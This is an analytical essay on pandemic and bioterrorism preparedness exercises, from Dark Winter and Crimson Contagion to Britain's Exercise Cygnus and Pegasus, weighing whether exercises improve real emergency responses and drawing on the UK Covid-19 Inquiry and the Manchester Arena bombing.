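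The organisers defended their transmission figure on two grounds. European patients had been able to infect 10 to 20 people, according to the Johns Hopkins centre, and smallpox had never broken out in a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as that of the modern United States. Some outbreaks fit this picture. In 1970 an engineer who had returned to Meschede, in Germany, from Pakistan was the source of 19 other cases in a hospital, including a man who had walked into the lobby by mistake and left. In Recoil Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter*, an interviewee who is evidently Larsen offers a third defence, that the criticism is irrelevant to the purpose of the exercise. He also remembers the number as three, which was the figure for Atlantic Storm.

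Barrett's history of the Yugoslav outbreak allows a rough check. A pilgrim who had returned from Mecca apparently infected 11 people, and the next round of infection produced 142 cases, or about 13 for each of the 11. The outbreak totalled 174 cases, so those 142 can have led to only about 20 more. Ten new infections per case is therefore a reasonable figure for the weeks before doctors recognised a disease that the country had not seen for four decades. It is far too high for the weeks afterwards, when the government was isolating suspected cases and vaccinating the entire population, but Dark Winter's forecast continued the tenfold growth through successive rounds of infection.

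Barrett accepts that, without foreign help, Yugoslavia might have continued along the path that Dark Winter predicted. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether American officials could have found enough vaccine and isolated enough patients in the first few weeks. Lane thought it "totally unrealistic" to assume they would fail to isolate the sick. Denver's officials had failed to do so in an exercise a year before Dark Winter, though the cases were invented.

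Larsen's defence holds for some findings, since governors and presidents could quarrel over the National Guard whether each patient infected three people or ten. But the claims about how much vaccine the country needed and how many Americans might die depended on that number, and those were the claims that alarmed people.

Barrett's main complaint was that Dark Winter's designers also left out public distrust of the government. They took the exercise's rate of spread from the Yugoslav outbreak, where distrust had helped to produce that rate. Kosovo had 5% of Yugoslavia's population and 71% of the cases. Most of the vaccination teams sent there consisted of soldiers, few of whom spoke Albanian, and many Kosovo Albanians distrusted the government too much to name their contacts. The players in Dark Winter raised the subject of public trust anyway, but the exercise could not test it.

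### Did Dark Winter change US smallpox policy?

Participants described the exercise at a House of Representatives hearing on 23 July 2001, but relatively few people heard about it at first, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. After the attacks of 11 September, while Lower Manhattan was still smouldering, Vice President Dick Cheney watched tapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing. About three weeks after the attacks, a letter containing anthrax reached a media company in Florida, and more letters followed.

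Barrett credits the briefings with winning support for a proposed national smallpox vaccination campaign, and Scientific American reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to Dark Winter several times. The government's voluntary plan was to vaccinate 10.5 million people in phases, but it stopped after about 40,000 health workers and 500,000 military personnel because side effects were relatively frequent, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. Lane had originally wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 first responders, close to the number of health workers vaccinated, and then only people who came into contact with a patient.

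It is much harder to say how much credit the exercises deserve for the policy. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, a study of how US biodefence institutions developed, treats September 11 and the anthrax letters as the events that changed the agenda, and they would probably have done so without any exercise. The national stockpile of medicines grew from roughly $50 million to more than $600 million after the attacks, according to the National Defense University. By the time of Dark Winter, as its organisers noted, the CDC had contracted a company to make 40 million new doses of smallpox vaccine, so the government was already dealing with the shortage that shocked the players.

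Dark Winter probably made an existing worry about smallpox more persuasive, but nobody can measure by how much because the anthrax attacks followed within three months. The best argument for its influence is that the government's big vaccination campaign after the attacks was against smallpox, even though the letters contained anthrax, which does not normally pass between people. The exercise had given officials a vivid picture of a smallpox attack, and its briefings had hinted that Iraq was responsible, which fitted their suspicions at the time. But smallpox was already a priority. Lakoff describes a 1999 meeting of government biodefence experts at which everyone ranked it as the main biological threat.

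Barrett cites a survey of 539 local public health agencies in which 53% reported that preparing for bioterrorism had diverted significant resources from work such as prenatal care and school immunisation.

### Atlantic Storm: sharing vaccine between allies, 2005

On 14 January 2005, current and former officials from Europe and North America played heads of government at an emergency summit. The scenario was again a smallpox attack. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm* lists O'Toole, Inglesby and Larsen on the executive committee. The audience included diplomats, congressional staff, health officials and journalists.

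Vaccine was the central issue. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands had enough for their whole populations, while Italy and Sweden could vaccinate about 10% of theirs and Turkey 1%, according to CIDRAP's *Smallpox exercise shows shortages of vaccine*. Turkey demanded immediate shipments from its NATO allies. Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state playing the president, replied that the American public objected to sharing vaccine with countries that had not supported the United States.

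The stock figures were real, and a researcher could have collected them without an exercise. The exercise also showed an experienced diplomat refusing an ally when she had to answer on the spot. She was playing a president, and a real one would face other pressures, such as the chance that an uncontrolled outbreak in Turkey would reach the United States. Even so, her answer showed that NATO governments would do better to decide before an attack whether to share their stocks. The organisers published recommendations and the BBC broadcast a report, but it is difficult to link any particular policy change to the exercise.

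### Clade X: an engineered virus, 2018

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hosted Clade X in Washington on 15 May 2018. Ten people prominent in national security or epidemic response played US leaders in simulated White House meetings. PreventionWeb's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* summarises the scenario. A new respiratory disease appears in Germany and Venezuela. A fringe group that wants to shrink the human population claims to have released it, and investigators confirm that the group's scientists engineered the virus. There is no vaccine, and within a year the disease kills 150 million people, 15 million of them in the United States.

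The virus was only moderately contagious and moderately lethal, so it was less extreme than the one in Dark Winter, but it killed far more people in total. This exercise is the closest of the group to an AI-assisted attack, since the players faced an unfamiliar agent for which nobody had stockpiled anything. But attribution was easy because the attackers confessed and the authorities confirmed it, so the players did not have to decide how to act on incomplete evidence about who was responsible.

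At the end of the exercise, the centre presented six policy goals, including the capability to produce vaccines and drugs against new pathogens in months instead of years. The organisers planned to analyse the players' unscripted discussions over the following weeks, so they must have settled on at least some of the goals before studying what the players did. The goals are better read as the centre's own programme, which the exercise illustrated. Companies later produced Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, but they relied on research that had begun long before 2018. In October 2019 the centre held another exercise, Event 201, about a natural coronavirus pandemic.

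### The same faults, or the same designers?

| Exercise | What ran short | Where authority or cooperation broke down | Principal designers or organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF, 2000 | Antibiotics, hospital staff, isolation rooms | Between agencies on conference calls; accounts differ on whether authority was unclear | US government |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Smallpox vaccine | Between governors and the federal government | O'Toole, Inglesby, Larsen, DeMier |
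| Atlantic Storm, 2005 | Smallpox vaccine in most countries | Between allies | O'Toole, Inglesby, Larsen and others |
| Clade X, 2018 | Any vaccine at all | Among federal policies | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |

Every exercise in the table includes shortages, but the designers wrote them into the scenarios. Almost any designer would do so, because ample vaccine would leave senior officials with little to argue about. The exercises support the conclusion that scarcity would force painful choices, but estimating how scarce supplies would be in a real attack requires data on stocks and factories.

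Disputes over authority are more informative because they depend on what players do, but the overlap between designers seriously weakens this evidence. In *Smallpox*, a fictional attack published two years before Dark Winter, O'Toole (1999) said she wanted to encourage a review of whether institutions could communicate quickly and coordinate their actions. She and Inglesby then reported coordination problems in TOPOFF and built later exercises around them. Because the teams overlapped, the three exercises are not three independent observations. The designers may have kept returning to the problem because it was real, but their exercises alone can't show that.

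Some evidence comes from outside this group. Hoffman and Norton, who had a professional interest in making Colorado look good, still described slow decisions and agencies that preferred their own command centres. Savoia and colleagues found many information-sharing problems in real emergencies too.

The later TOPOFF exercises are the best check, because the government repeated the exercise in different cities with different players. Between the first and the third, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, partly to coordinate the federal response. Yet during the third exercise, in 2005, people in New Jersey were unsure whether local or federal officials were in charge. The disagreement over masks that year was between two real agencies about real guidance, so it would have existed regardless of how many people caught plague in the scenario.

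## What happened to the lessons of Exercise Cygnus and Crimson Contagion?

Covid-19 makes it possible to compare players' decisions in several exercises with a real response. This can't be done for the earlier Dark Winter exercise, because no smallpox attack followed it. British officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in February 2016 and an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus that October. The US government rehearsed another influenza pandemic, Crimson Contagion, in August 2019 and finished its report in January 2020, the month the country confirmed its first Covid-19 case.

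### Exercise Alice: a coronavirus in England, 2016

The best evidence about the British exercises comes from the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which heard witnesses on oath and considered more than 200 written statements and 100,000 documents on the country's preparedness.

Exercise Alice was a tabletop exercise about Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. South Korea had an outbreak in 2015, and England's chief medical officer had raised concerns about whether England could handle a large one. Officials from the Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England, then the national public health agency, met in London on 15 February 2016. Their scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts.

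The participants asked how South Korea had managed its outbreak and learned that it had quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether England could do the same, whether it could put people up in hotels, and whether the law allowed it. As a compromise, they suggested asking contacts to isolate at home, with a health protection specialist getting in touch with them every day.

Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, including developing a diagnostic test with a plan for scaling it up, writing a briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation for different groups of contacts. The Department of Health was responsible for assigning each action to someone but never did, so the exercise had no real improvement plan.

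Sir Christopher Wormald, who became the department's most senior official three months after the exercise, told the Inquiry that staff had partly pursued some of the actions. They never wrote the paper on South Korea or the quarantine plan. The department had set up a separate study of quarantine in East Asia, but paused it during what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise" and had not resumed it by 2020.

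The briefing paper would have taken one official perhaps a few weeks. In September 2020 the department conceded that understanding more fully how Asian countries responded might have allowed it to start building testing systems earlier. Officials could not have learned from Alice how to run a national testing programme, since its scenario stopped at 50 confirmed cases, but it did direct them to the country whose methods they would most need to understand four years later.

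### Exercise Cygnus: an influenza pandemic, October 2016

Cygnus was much larger. More than 950 people took part from 18 to 20 October 2016. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the devolved nations, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and other local bodies. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's national crisis centre. The organisers described Cygnus as a command post exercise, in which team leaders work from the posts they would use in an emergency but front-line staff do not take part. It therefore resembled a functional exercise.

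Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise report drew four main conclusions and 22 detailed lessons. One conclusion was that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

The scenario largely determined that conclusion, because few health systems could cope with half the population falling ill. The detailed lessons are better evidence because they concern real plans and habits. Some organisations had planned without consulting others. Participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of referring to the plans. The health service intended to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but the exercise raised the question of how much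 support social care would have to give.

In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed influenza, which the prime minister, Theresa May, called the greatest risk facing the country. They agreed to consider whether non-essential workers should stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. The record of the meeting does not mention Cygnus's conclusion that Britain could not cope.

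The following month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on Cygnus. Its work plan covered the reorganisation of hospitals, social care, the management of deaths, staff absence in essential industries, a draft emergency law and a new communications strategy. It left out all three ideas that ministers had agreed in February to pursue.

| Date | What happened to the work |
|---|---|
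| April 2017 | The board plans to finish everything by early 2018 |
| August 2017 | The head of the government's emergency planning secretariat warns of a lack of resources for the programme |
| April 2018 | Two ministers set out actions for another 12 months and promise an update in early 2019 |
| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| 23 January 2020 | The board meets again, about a week before Britain confirms its first Covid-19 cases |
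| June 2020 | A progress table shows 14 of the 22 lessons still incomplete |

Eight lessons were complete more than three and a half years after Exercise Cygnus. The committee of ministers that had commissioned the work did not meet after February 2017. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand", but the existence of a board with a work plan did not show that it was meeting.

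When Covid-19 arrived, Scotland had not completed eight of the 22 recommendations, including those on social care capacity, the fitting of protective masks and a new pandemic strategy. Welsh officials postponed some work while they waited for the UK board to update the 2011 national strategy, but the board did not do so. Northern Ireland paused its work on health and social care in 2019 and had not restarted it when the pandemic began.

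### What Covid-19 showed about Alice and Cygnus

The finished work had some value. The draft law gave the government a starting point for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020, and officials had made progress on plans for managing excess deaths.

Social care is the clearest case of a correct warning that nobody acted on in time. Officials had identified the problem in exercises in Wales in 2014 and across the UK in 2016, the latter being Exercise Cygnus. In March 2020 the health service in England told hospitals to discharge patients who no longer needed a bed, some of them to care homes. Officials were supposed to have worked out the consequences of this kind of move after Cygnus. The Inquiry found that they had consistently flagged social care as a problem but had not addressed it.

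The lessons on protective equipment concerned both quantity and delivery. Participants in Alice had stressed the need for enough equipment, and Scottish exercises in 2016 and 2018 had identified problems with supply, distribution and mask fitting. Wormald told the Inquiry that the country as a whole never ran out but that individual places did, and Hancock described difficulty getting supplies out of the stockpiles quickly.

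Completing every lesson from Cygnus would have done little for testing and contact tracing. Public Health England had designed its system for a few hundred cases of a dangerous infection, and its former chief executive told the Inquiry that nobody had ever planned for it to do mass testing. The government had to build a national system from scratch during the pandemic. The action from Alice to plan for more testing was closer to what the country needed, but it concerned a much smaller outbreak.

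The Inquiry concluded that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had held better exercises and acted on earlier ones. This is convincing for social care and the study of quarantine. It is harder to judge how many deaths those preparations would have prevented, since ministers would still have had to decide to use them in time. The Inquiry also chose its examples with hindsight. An official in 2017 could not easily have picked out, from dozens of findings across 15 years of exercises, the ones that would matter for Covid-19.

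Even so, officials could have noticed at the time that problems were recurring. In June 2003 an exercise about SARS, another coronavirus disease, revealed problems with contact tracing, protective equipment, extra hospital capacity and the division of responsibilities between departments, and later exercises repeatedly found the same ones.

### Why Britain did not act

Officials planned for influenza, and none of the exercises the Inquiry examined in any of the four nations rehearsed a new disease on the scale of a pandemic, so nobody practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Cygnus began in week seven of the simulated pandemic, too late for participants to try to stop the virus early. Exercise Alice simulated a coronavirus in a few dozen people, and eight months later Cygnus simulated influenza in half the population. The Inquiry found that nobody in the health department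 or Public Health England had considered the two together and asked how the country might slow a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

This fault matters a good deal for deliberate outbreaks. An attacker need not choose the disease that a government has planned for.

The second cause was a staff shortage. From late 2018 the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 its emergency planning secretariat decided to put those preparations first and pause all but a few other activities. Some former ministers defended the choice. Oliver Dowden, who had been a Cabinet Office minister, said Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Officials had also built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more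 about supply chains.

Dowden has a point about supplies, but Yellowhammer cannot explain the whole delay. The board had already missed its original deadline of early 2018 when work on a no-deal exit took over, and the Inquiry judged that the programme would have been late regardless. The Inquiry also heard that emergencies had forced the Cabinet Office to shift its priorities at least 32 times since 2009, so planners should expect frequent interruptions if pandemic work stops whenever something more urgent happens.

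Secrecy kept the findings from people who could have used them. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums in England and Wales took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report in 2020 only because another organisation had gone to court. It did not learn that Alice had taken place until the autumn of 2022. Its chief executive said knowing about the possible importance of quarantine would have changed local plans. The Royal College of Nursing and private care home companies could not learn from Cygnus either, although several of its lessons were about nurses and care homes.

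Publishing the finding that a country cannot cope with a pandemic is embarrassing, and publishing a report on a bioterrorism exercise could help an attacker. But the Cygnus report dealt mainly with staffing, planning and care capacity, and it is hard to see how an enemy could have used it to do harm in 2017.

The Inquiry also blamed bureaucracy and a loss of institutional memory as officials and ministers changed jobs. It accused governments of treating exercise reports as ends in themselves and of using jargon that disguised unfinished work.

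### Crimson Contagion: the United States, 2019

Crimson Contagion was a series of exercises that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran from January to August 2019. Two tabletop exercises and a seminar led up to a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), more than 35 operations centres worked on the same simulated emergency, and the participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional groups, and 87 hospitals.

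Crimson Contagion simulated a pandemic caused by a new strain of bird flu. Tourists fall ill in China and fly home, the virus spreads between people, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The United States has a stockpile of vaccine against related strains, but it matches the new strain only well enough to serve as a first dose. The exercise started 47 days after the first American case in the scenario. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital treatment and 586,000 to die. Covid-19 deaths in the United States passed 586,000 in the spring of 2021.

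HHS held Crimson Contagion partly to see what would happen in an emergency that FEMA did not lead. FEMA has the money and legal powers to run the response to an ordinary disaster, but federal plans put HHS in charge in a pandemic, with FEMA in support. A 2016 presidential directive allowed this arrangement but gave HHS no way to fund other departments or assign them tasks. An earlier directive, from 2003, put the homeland security secretary, whose department includes FEMA, in charge of coordinating federal operations.

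Before the exercise, officials disagreed about what the plans meant. Some thought HHS led everything, while others thought it led on health and FEMA handled the wider consequences. The players followed the second reading. On the first day, HHS sent the White House's National Security Council its briefing for senior leaders. On the second day, FEMA sent its own, which contained some different information, and senior officials did not know which to use. The two agencies' computer systems also could not exchange data, so staff copied requests from one to the other by hand.

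States also had trouble requesting supplies. There was no standard form, so some officials wrote essay-like requests. Federal agencies often did not acknowledge requests, so states sent them again, which slowed the process further. One state asked for all the ventilators it believed the federal government had set aside for it, and HHS refused because it disagreed with the state's assessment of its needs.

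HHS also had very little money for a response. Participants estimated that making vaccine alone would cost $6.2 billion, and evaluators recommended a contingency fund of $10 billion. American factories could not make enough vaccine, masks, needles or syringes, and participants expected other countries to keep their own supplies.

These findings are stronger than Dark Winter's. In August 2019 two real agencies, working with their own staff and systems, sent the National Security Council different briefings. Participants also described real limits on American manufacturing, whereas Dark Winter's designers had chosen how much vaccine their players would have. The organisers acknowledge in the report's footnotes that some findings are weaker. For instance, state and federal officials were confused about which of many conference calls to join, but the organisers note that agencies would probably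 have settled the details of the calls by day 47 of a real outbreak.

Comparing the findings with events in 2020 gives a mixed picture.

| What players found in August 2019 | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Nobody was sure whether HHS or FEMA was in charge | Leadership of the response passed from the health secretary to the vice-president in February, and FEMA took over its coordination in March |
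| A request to Congress for money could take two months or more | Congress approved $8.3 billion within two weeks of the White House's request |
| A nationwide emergency declaration, which would open up FEMA's funds, was unlikely | The president made one on 13 March |
| Nobody knew whether the Defense Production Act could make companies produce medical supplies | The president invoked it on 18 March |
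| The country would run short of masks and other supplies | Hospitals ran short of masks, and states bid against each other for supplies |
| School districts closed at different times, which caused confusion | Schools closed on different dates, though almost all had closed by the end of March |

The exercise's findings were right about leadership and shortages but too pessimistic about money and legal powers, because participants had judged what was possible from precedent. Before 2020, the only disease for which a president had declared this kind of emergency was West Nile virus, in two states in 2000. In 2020 a frightened government did things that officials in the exercise had thought unlikely, and Congress acted faster than usual. Exercise organisers should therefore be cautious about findings such as "the law would not allow this" or "there would be no money", which are accurate at the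 start of a crisis but can be out of date within days.

Like Cygnus, Crimson Contagion skipped the beginning of the outbreak. It started on day 47, and the equivalent point for Covid-19, 47 days after the first confirmed American case, fell in early March 2020. In the weeks before that, faulty test kits from the CDC had left the country unable to tell how far the virus had spread, a problem the exercise started too late to reveal.

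### The five months after Crimson Contagion

Crimson Contagion ended on 16 August 2019. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October, and the final version is dated January 2020. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons.

Congress could not have carried out the biggest recommendations in the five months between August and January. These included rewriting emergency law, creating a $10 billion fund and building up a domestic industry for masks and syringes. Other recommendations needed only a few meetings. HHS and FEMA could have agreed on a single briefing for the White House, a standard form for state requests and a clearly labelled schedule of calls. They could have started on these before the final report, since they had seen the problems in August.

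HHS also restricted circulation of its report, instructing holders to share it only with people who needed to know and to keep it in a locked container when unattended. HHS released the report in September 2020, in response to a freedom of information request made that May.

Crimson Contagion probably didn't fail only because the pandemic came so soon. British officials had more than three years after Cygnus, and a board whose only job was to act on it, but they completed only about a third of the lessons. With a few more years, the Americans might have done better on shortages, or they might have moved their staff to some other emergency.

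### South Korea's exercise of December 2019

South Korea's last exercise before Covid-19 resembled the real outbreak even more closely. Reuters reported in March 2020 that about two dozen infectious disease experts had held a tabletop exercise at the national disease control agency on 17 December 2019. In their scenario, a South Korean family develops pneumonia after a trip to China, where an unidentified disease has appeared. The experts worked out a procedure for identifying an unknown pathogen and methods of testing for it, which they told Reuters they used when the first suspected Covid-19 patient arrived in January.

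The exercise itself is known to have produced only a procedure and a set of test methods. These were useful, but a month was too short to build laboratories or hospital wards, which South Korea had started on after MERS. The Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the country had added isolation beds and rooms with ventilators, and had developed a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly increase testing. South Korea had learned these lessons from a real outbreak, and the exercise let the people responsible for testing practise with what the country already had.

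The credit given to the exercise also comes from the people who ran it, after their response had succeeded. Their agency might have identified the virus just as quickly without the exercise, especially since Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence in January. The scenario also resembled the real outbreak by luck. If the next new disease had been a mosquito-borne virus in South America, the exercise would probably have attracted little attention.

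Still, both the South Korean exercise and Alice were small tabletop exercises about a coronavirus. The South Korean participants were the specialists who would have to do the work, and they left with something they could use themselves, while Alice led to 12 tasks for people other than its participants.

### Exercise Pegasus and Britain's new rules

One of the Covid-19 Inquiry's two recommendations about exercises is that the UK government and the devolved administrations hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It should cover every stage from the first cases to repeated waves over several years, and consider how to help vulnerable people. Experts who examined papers from 12 earlier exercises for the Inquiry found no mention of vulnerable people's particular needs.

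The second recommendation is that governments should publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. The action plan should name the organisation responsible for each step, and the reports and plans should all go into one online archive. If these rules had applied to Cygnus, its findings would have been public by January 2017 and its action plan by April 2017. Councils and care home companies could then have asked in 2018 why so little had happened, although the rules would not have given the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board more staff.

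The Inquiry also proposed that a red team of outside experts should challenge the planning of exercises. In 2016, such a group might have asked why the country was rehearsing only for influenza on a national scale.

Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025, was the first big test of the new approach, and its design corrects several faults of Cygnus. The virus was a new enterovirus, from a family that usually causes mild illness but can lead to meningitis and paralysis, according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). The core days covered the emergence of the disease on 18 September, containment on 9 October and mitigation on 30 October, so players had to respond before it was widespread. NHS England has also described a pandemic response plan organised by how a disease spreads, beginning with airborne diseases, so it should depend less on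 planners guessing the right virus.

The government has been slower with the report. Live play finished on 5 November 2025, so a three-month deadline would have fallen in early February 2026. Instead, a health minister said in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025) that a single report would cover these phases and a fourth, on recovery, planned for 2026. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, said the recovery phase would take place in the summer and promised the report for the winter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026).

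Because the government is waiting to report on the whole exercise, councils, hospitals and charities must wait more than a year for the full findings on containment, the stage where speed matters most. There is a reasonable argument for waiting, since recovery is connected to the earlier phases and a report on only three of the four might mislead. But the government could have published a short report on the first three phases and added to it later.

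The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in 2026, already draws on early results from Pegasus as well as on the Inquiry. It replaces the influenza strategy of 2011. Revising that strategy was one of the tasks that followed Cygnus, but the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left it unfinished. The task took almost a decade to complete, by which time there had been a pandemic. The new strategy comes with about £1 billion of investment in health protection, according to *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, a news report by the trade association HEFMA.

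The follow-up to Pegasus has started better than the follow-up to Cygnus did, since the government now has money, a new strategy and a public promise to report. But the strategy came out before the full findings, so outside readers could not tell which problems Pegasus had revealed or whether the strategy dealt with the worst of them. The action plan will matter more than the strategy. Cygnus produced a long report and a board to carry it out, but the figure showing the lack of progress came from an internal table of 22 lessons that the public saw only after the pandemic had begun.

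## Do exercises make real responses better?

Governments keep holding exercises as large as Pegasus because they expect the exercises to improve the next real response. This assumes three things: participants learn something, organisations then improve their plans, and people perform better in a real emergency. Each can be true without the next. A nurse may learn her role in March and forget it by December, and a ministry may write a better plan that nobody uses. There is fairly good evidence that participants learn, some evidence that plans improve, and very little evidence about performance in real emergencies.

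### What participants learn

In *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017) searched four medical databases and analysed 86 studies, 65 of them American. Straight after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures, felt more competent and confident, and better understood their own and their partners' roles. It was unclear whether these gains lasted. Only a few studies reported long-term effects on people's work or effects on a real response.

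*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies. The review focused on how public health agencies should run exercises, so it leaves out some research on effects, but it gives a good idea of how researchers in this field collect evidence. Of the ten studies that evaluated a single exercise, nine relied at least partly on surveys or feedback from participants, and two also drew on evaluators. None of the 15 used records from a real emergency. Only six reported enough about their methods to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria, and in several studies the people who had developed the exercise also judged it.

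Participants' opinions are easy to collect and usually favourable. After a pandemic tabletop exercise, over 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. They may have been right, but they had not tested their preparedness in a real emergency. *Evaluating Simulations as Preparation for Health Crises like CoVID-19* (Reddin, Bang and Miles, 2021) describes a computer simulation in which six role-players made more than 50 decisions during an influenza pandemic. Afterwards, by contrast, participants were more likely to say that their organisations needed to improve their communications and planning.

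Both results count as learning, although one group came away reassured and the other worried. Reddin and colleagues warn that a badly designed exercise may create a false sense of security.

Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System*, found that simulations using markers on boards to represent patients have many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. They cost much less and still let staff practise sorting patients by urgency and working as a team.

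### Whether plans improve

According to the 2017 review, the organisational benefit that studies report most often is finding gaps in plans and procedures. Yet in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East and Africa*, participants gave exercises their lowest ratings for identifying key gaps. Both findings can be true, because an after-action report nearly always lists some gaps, but participants may doubt that they were the important ones. Finding gaps also doesn't ensure that officials fix them. British officials completed eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus.

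The best-documented case of a plan that did improve comes from Manchester. In March 2017 the region's health services were developing a plan to divide the casualties of a large attack among hospitals, so that each would know in advance how many patients to expect and of what kind. Exercise Elsa, held on 22 March, was a tabletop exercise in which 108 health managers and clinicians worked through the plan with about 400 imaginary casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff used the plan in real time for a simulated bombing and shooting at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

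The plan was still a draft when the ambulance service used it on the night of the Manchester Arena bombing. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020), one person involved said that nobody would have decided to use it without the confidence they had gained from the Socrates exercise. Staff had also fixed some simple problems that the exercises had revealed, so they could concentrate on supplying blood that night. The Manchester Arena Inquiry accepted that the plan had worked well, although its chair, Sir John Saunders, was concerned about how long patients had waited to reach hospital.

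This is good evidence because it links a specific exercise to a specific document, and someone outside the health service confirmed that the document was useful. The exercises may only have hastened a plan that the region would have adopted anyway, but the timing mattered because an attack came eight weeks later.

Skryabina and colleagues distinguish two kinds of organisational learning: single-loop, in which people correct a specific procedure, and double-loop, in which they also question the assumptions and policies behind it. They saw plenty of single-loop learning in Manchester but much less double-loop learning. For an unfamiliar threat such as an AI-assisted attack, it may be the assumptions that need correcting.

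### Whether the next real response goes better

The Manchester study is one of the few to survey people after a real attack and compare those who had taken part in an exercise with those who had not. Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff between August and December 2017 and received 86 replies, 79 about the Arena bombing and the rest about two attacks in London. Of the respondents, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ.

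| What staff rated or reported | Had exercised | Had not exercised | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Their own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.51 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| Their organisation's external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.41 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% | 0.79 |

People who had taken part in exercises felt better trained than people who had not, but they did not report a better response. Of 18 average ratings compared between the two groups, only the rating of their own training differed reliably, and that difference is too large to dismiss as luck even with 18 comparisons. In a separate set of questions, 79% of each group reported following their organisation's emergency plan during the response. The researchers mention a four-point scale for the ratings, but some averages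 are above 4, so the top score is unclear.

The survey may well understate the benefit. Staff who had exercised worked beside colleagues who had not, some of whom said they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If the benefit spread through a whole hospital, comparing two groups of its staff would miss most of it. Interviewees also described specific decisions. One clinician said the exercise was the reason they had kept operating theatre space free for head injuries, and believed this saved lives.

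The researchers overstate their evidence by calling it strong and objective. Staff rated themselves months after a response that the public had praised. The 21 interviewees had volunteered, and 13 had taken part in the exercises. Three of the five researchers had worked for the department that ran the exercises, though not on the teams that delivered them.

People also chose whether to take part in exercises. One interviewee said that some consultants "actively wanted to participate", and keen consultants may respond well to a bombing with or without a rehearsal. The two groups had similar jobs and years of experience, which makes the comparison fairer, but the survey could not measure keenness. The same problem affects comparisons between organisations. A hospital with enough staff and well-planned rotas can release people for a day's exercise, and it will probably also cope better with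 a real emergency.

*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* cites countries that had exercised together and reported that this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. But governments that agree to exercise with their neighbours are probably on good terms with them already, which may also have helped.

The police response to the Arena bombing is evidence that exercises do not always improve real responses. In May 2016 Greater Manchester Police took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock attack at a shopping centre. The force duty officer, who takes initial command of a major incident, had too much to do during the exercise. That year an inspector from the national police inspectorate warned an assistant chief constable that the problem needed urgent attention. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened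 by number of tasks’* (2022), the officer on duty a year later was struggling within half an hour of the explosion, and people could hardly reach him by phone. He did not tell the ambulance and fire services that he had declared Operation Plato, the planned response to a roaming armed terrorist. Saunders called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity".

The officer disputed this account. He told the inquiry that he had deliberately kept the declaration to himself because he feared the other services would not send their staff into the room where the bomb had exploded. Saunders did not accept this. If the officer was right, a second person at his desk might have made him easier to reach but would not have changed that decision. Greater Manchester Police accepted the inquiry's findings in full and admitted that it had not acted on lessons about the post from earlier exercises.

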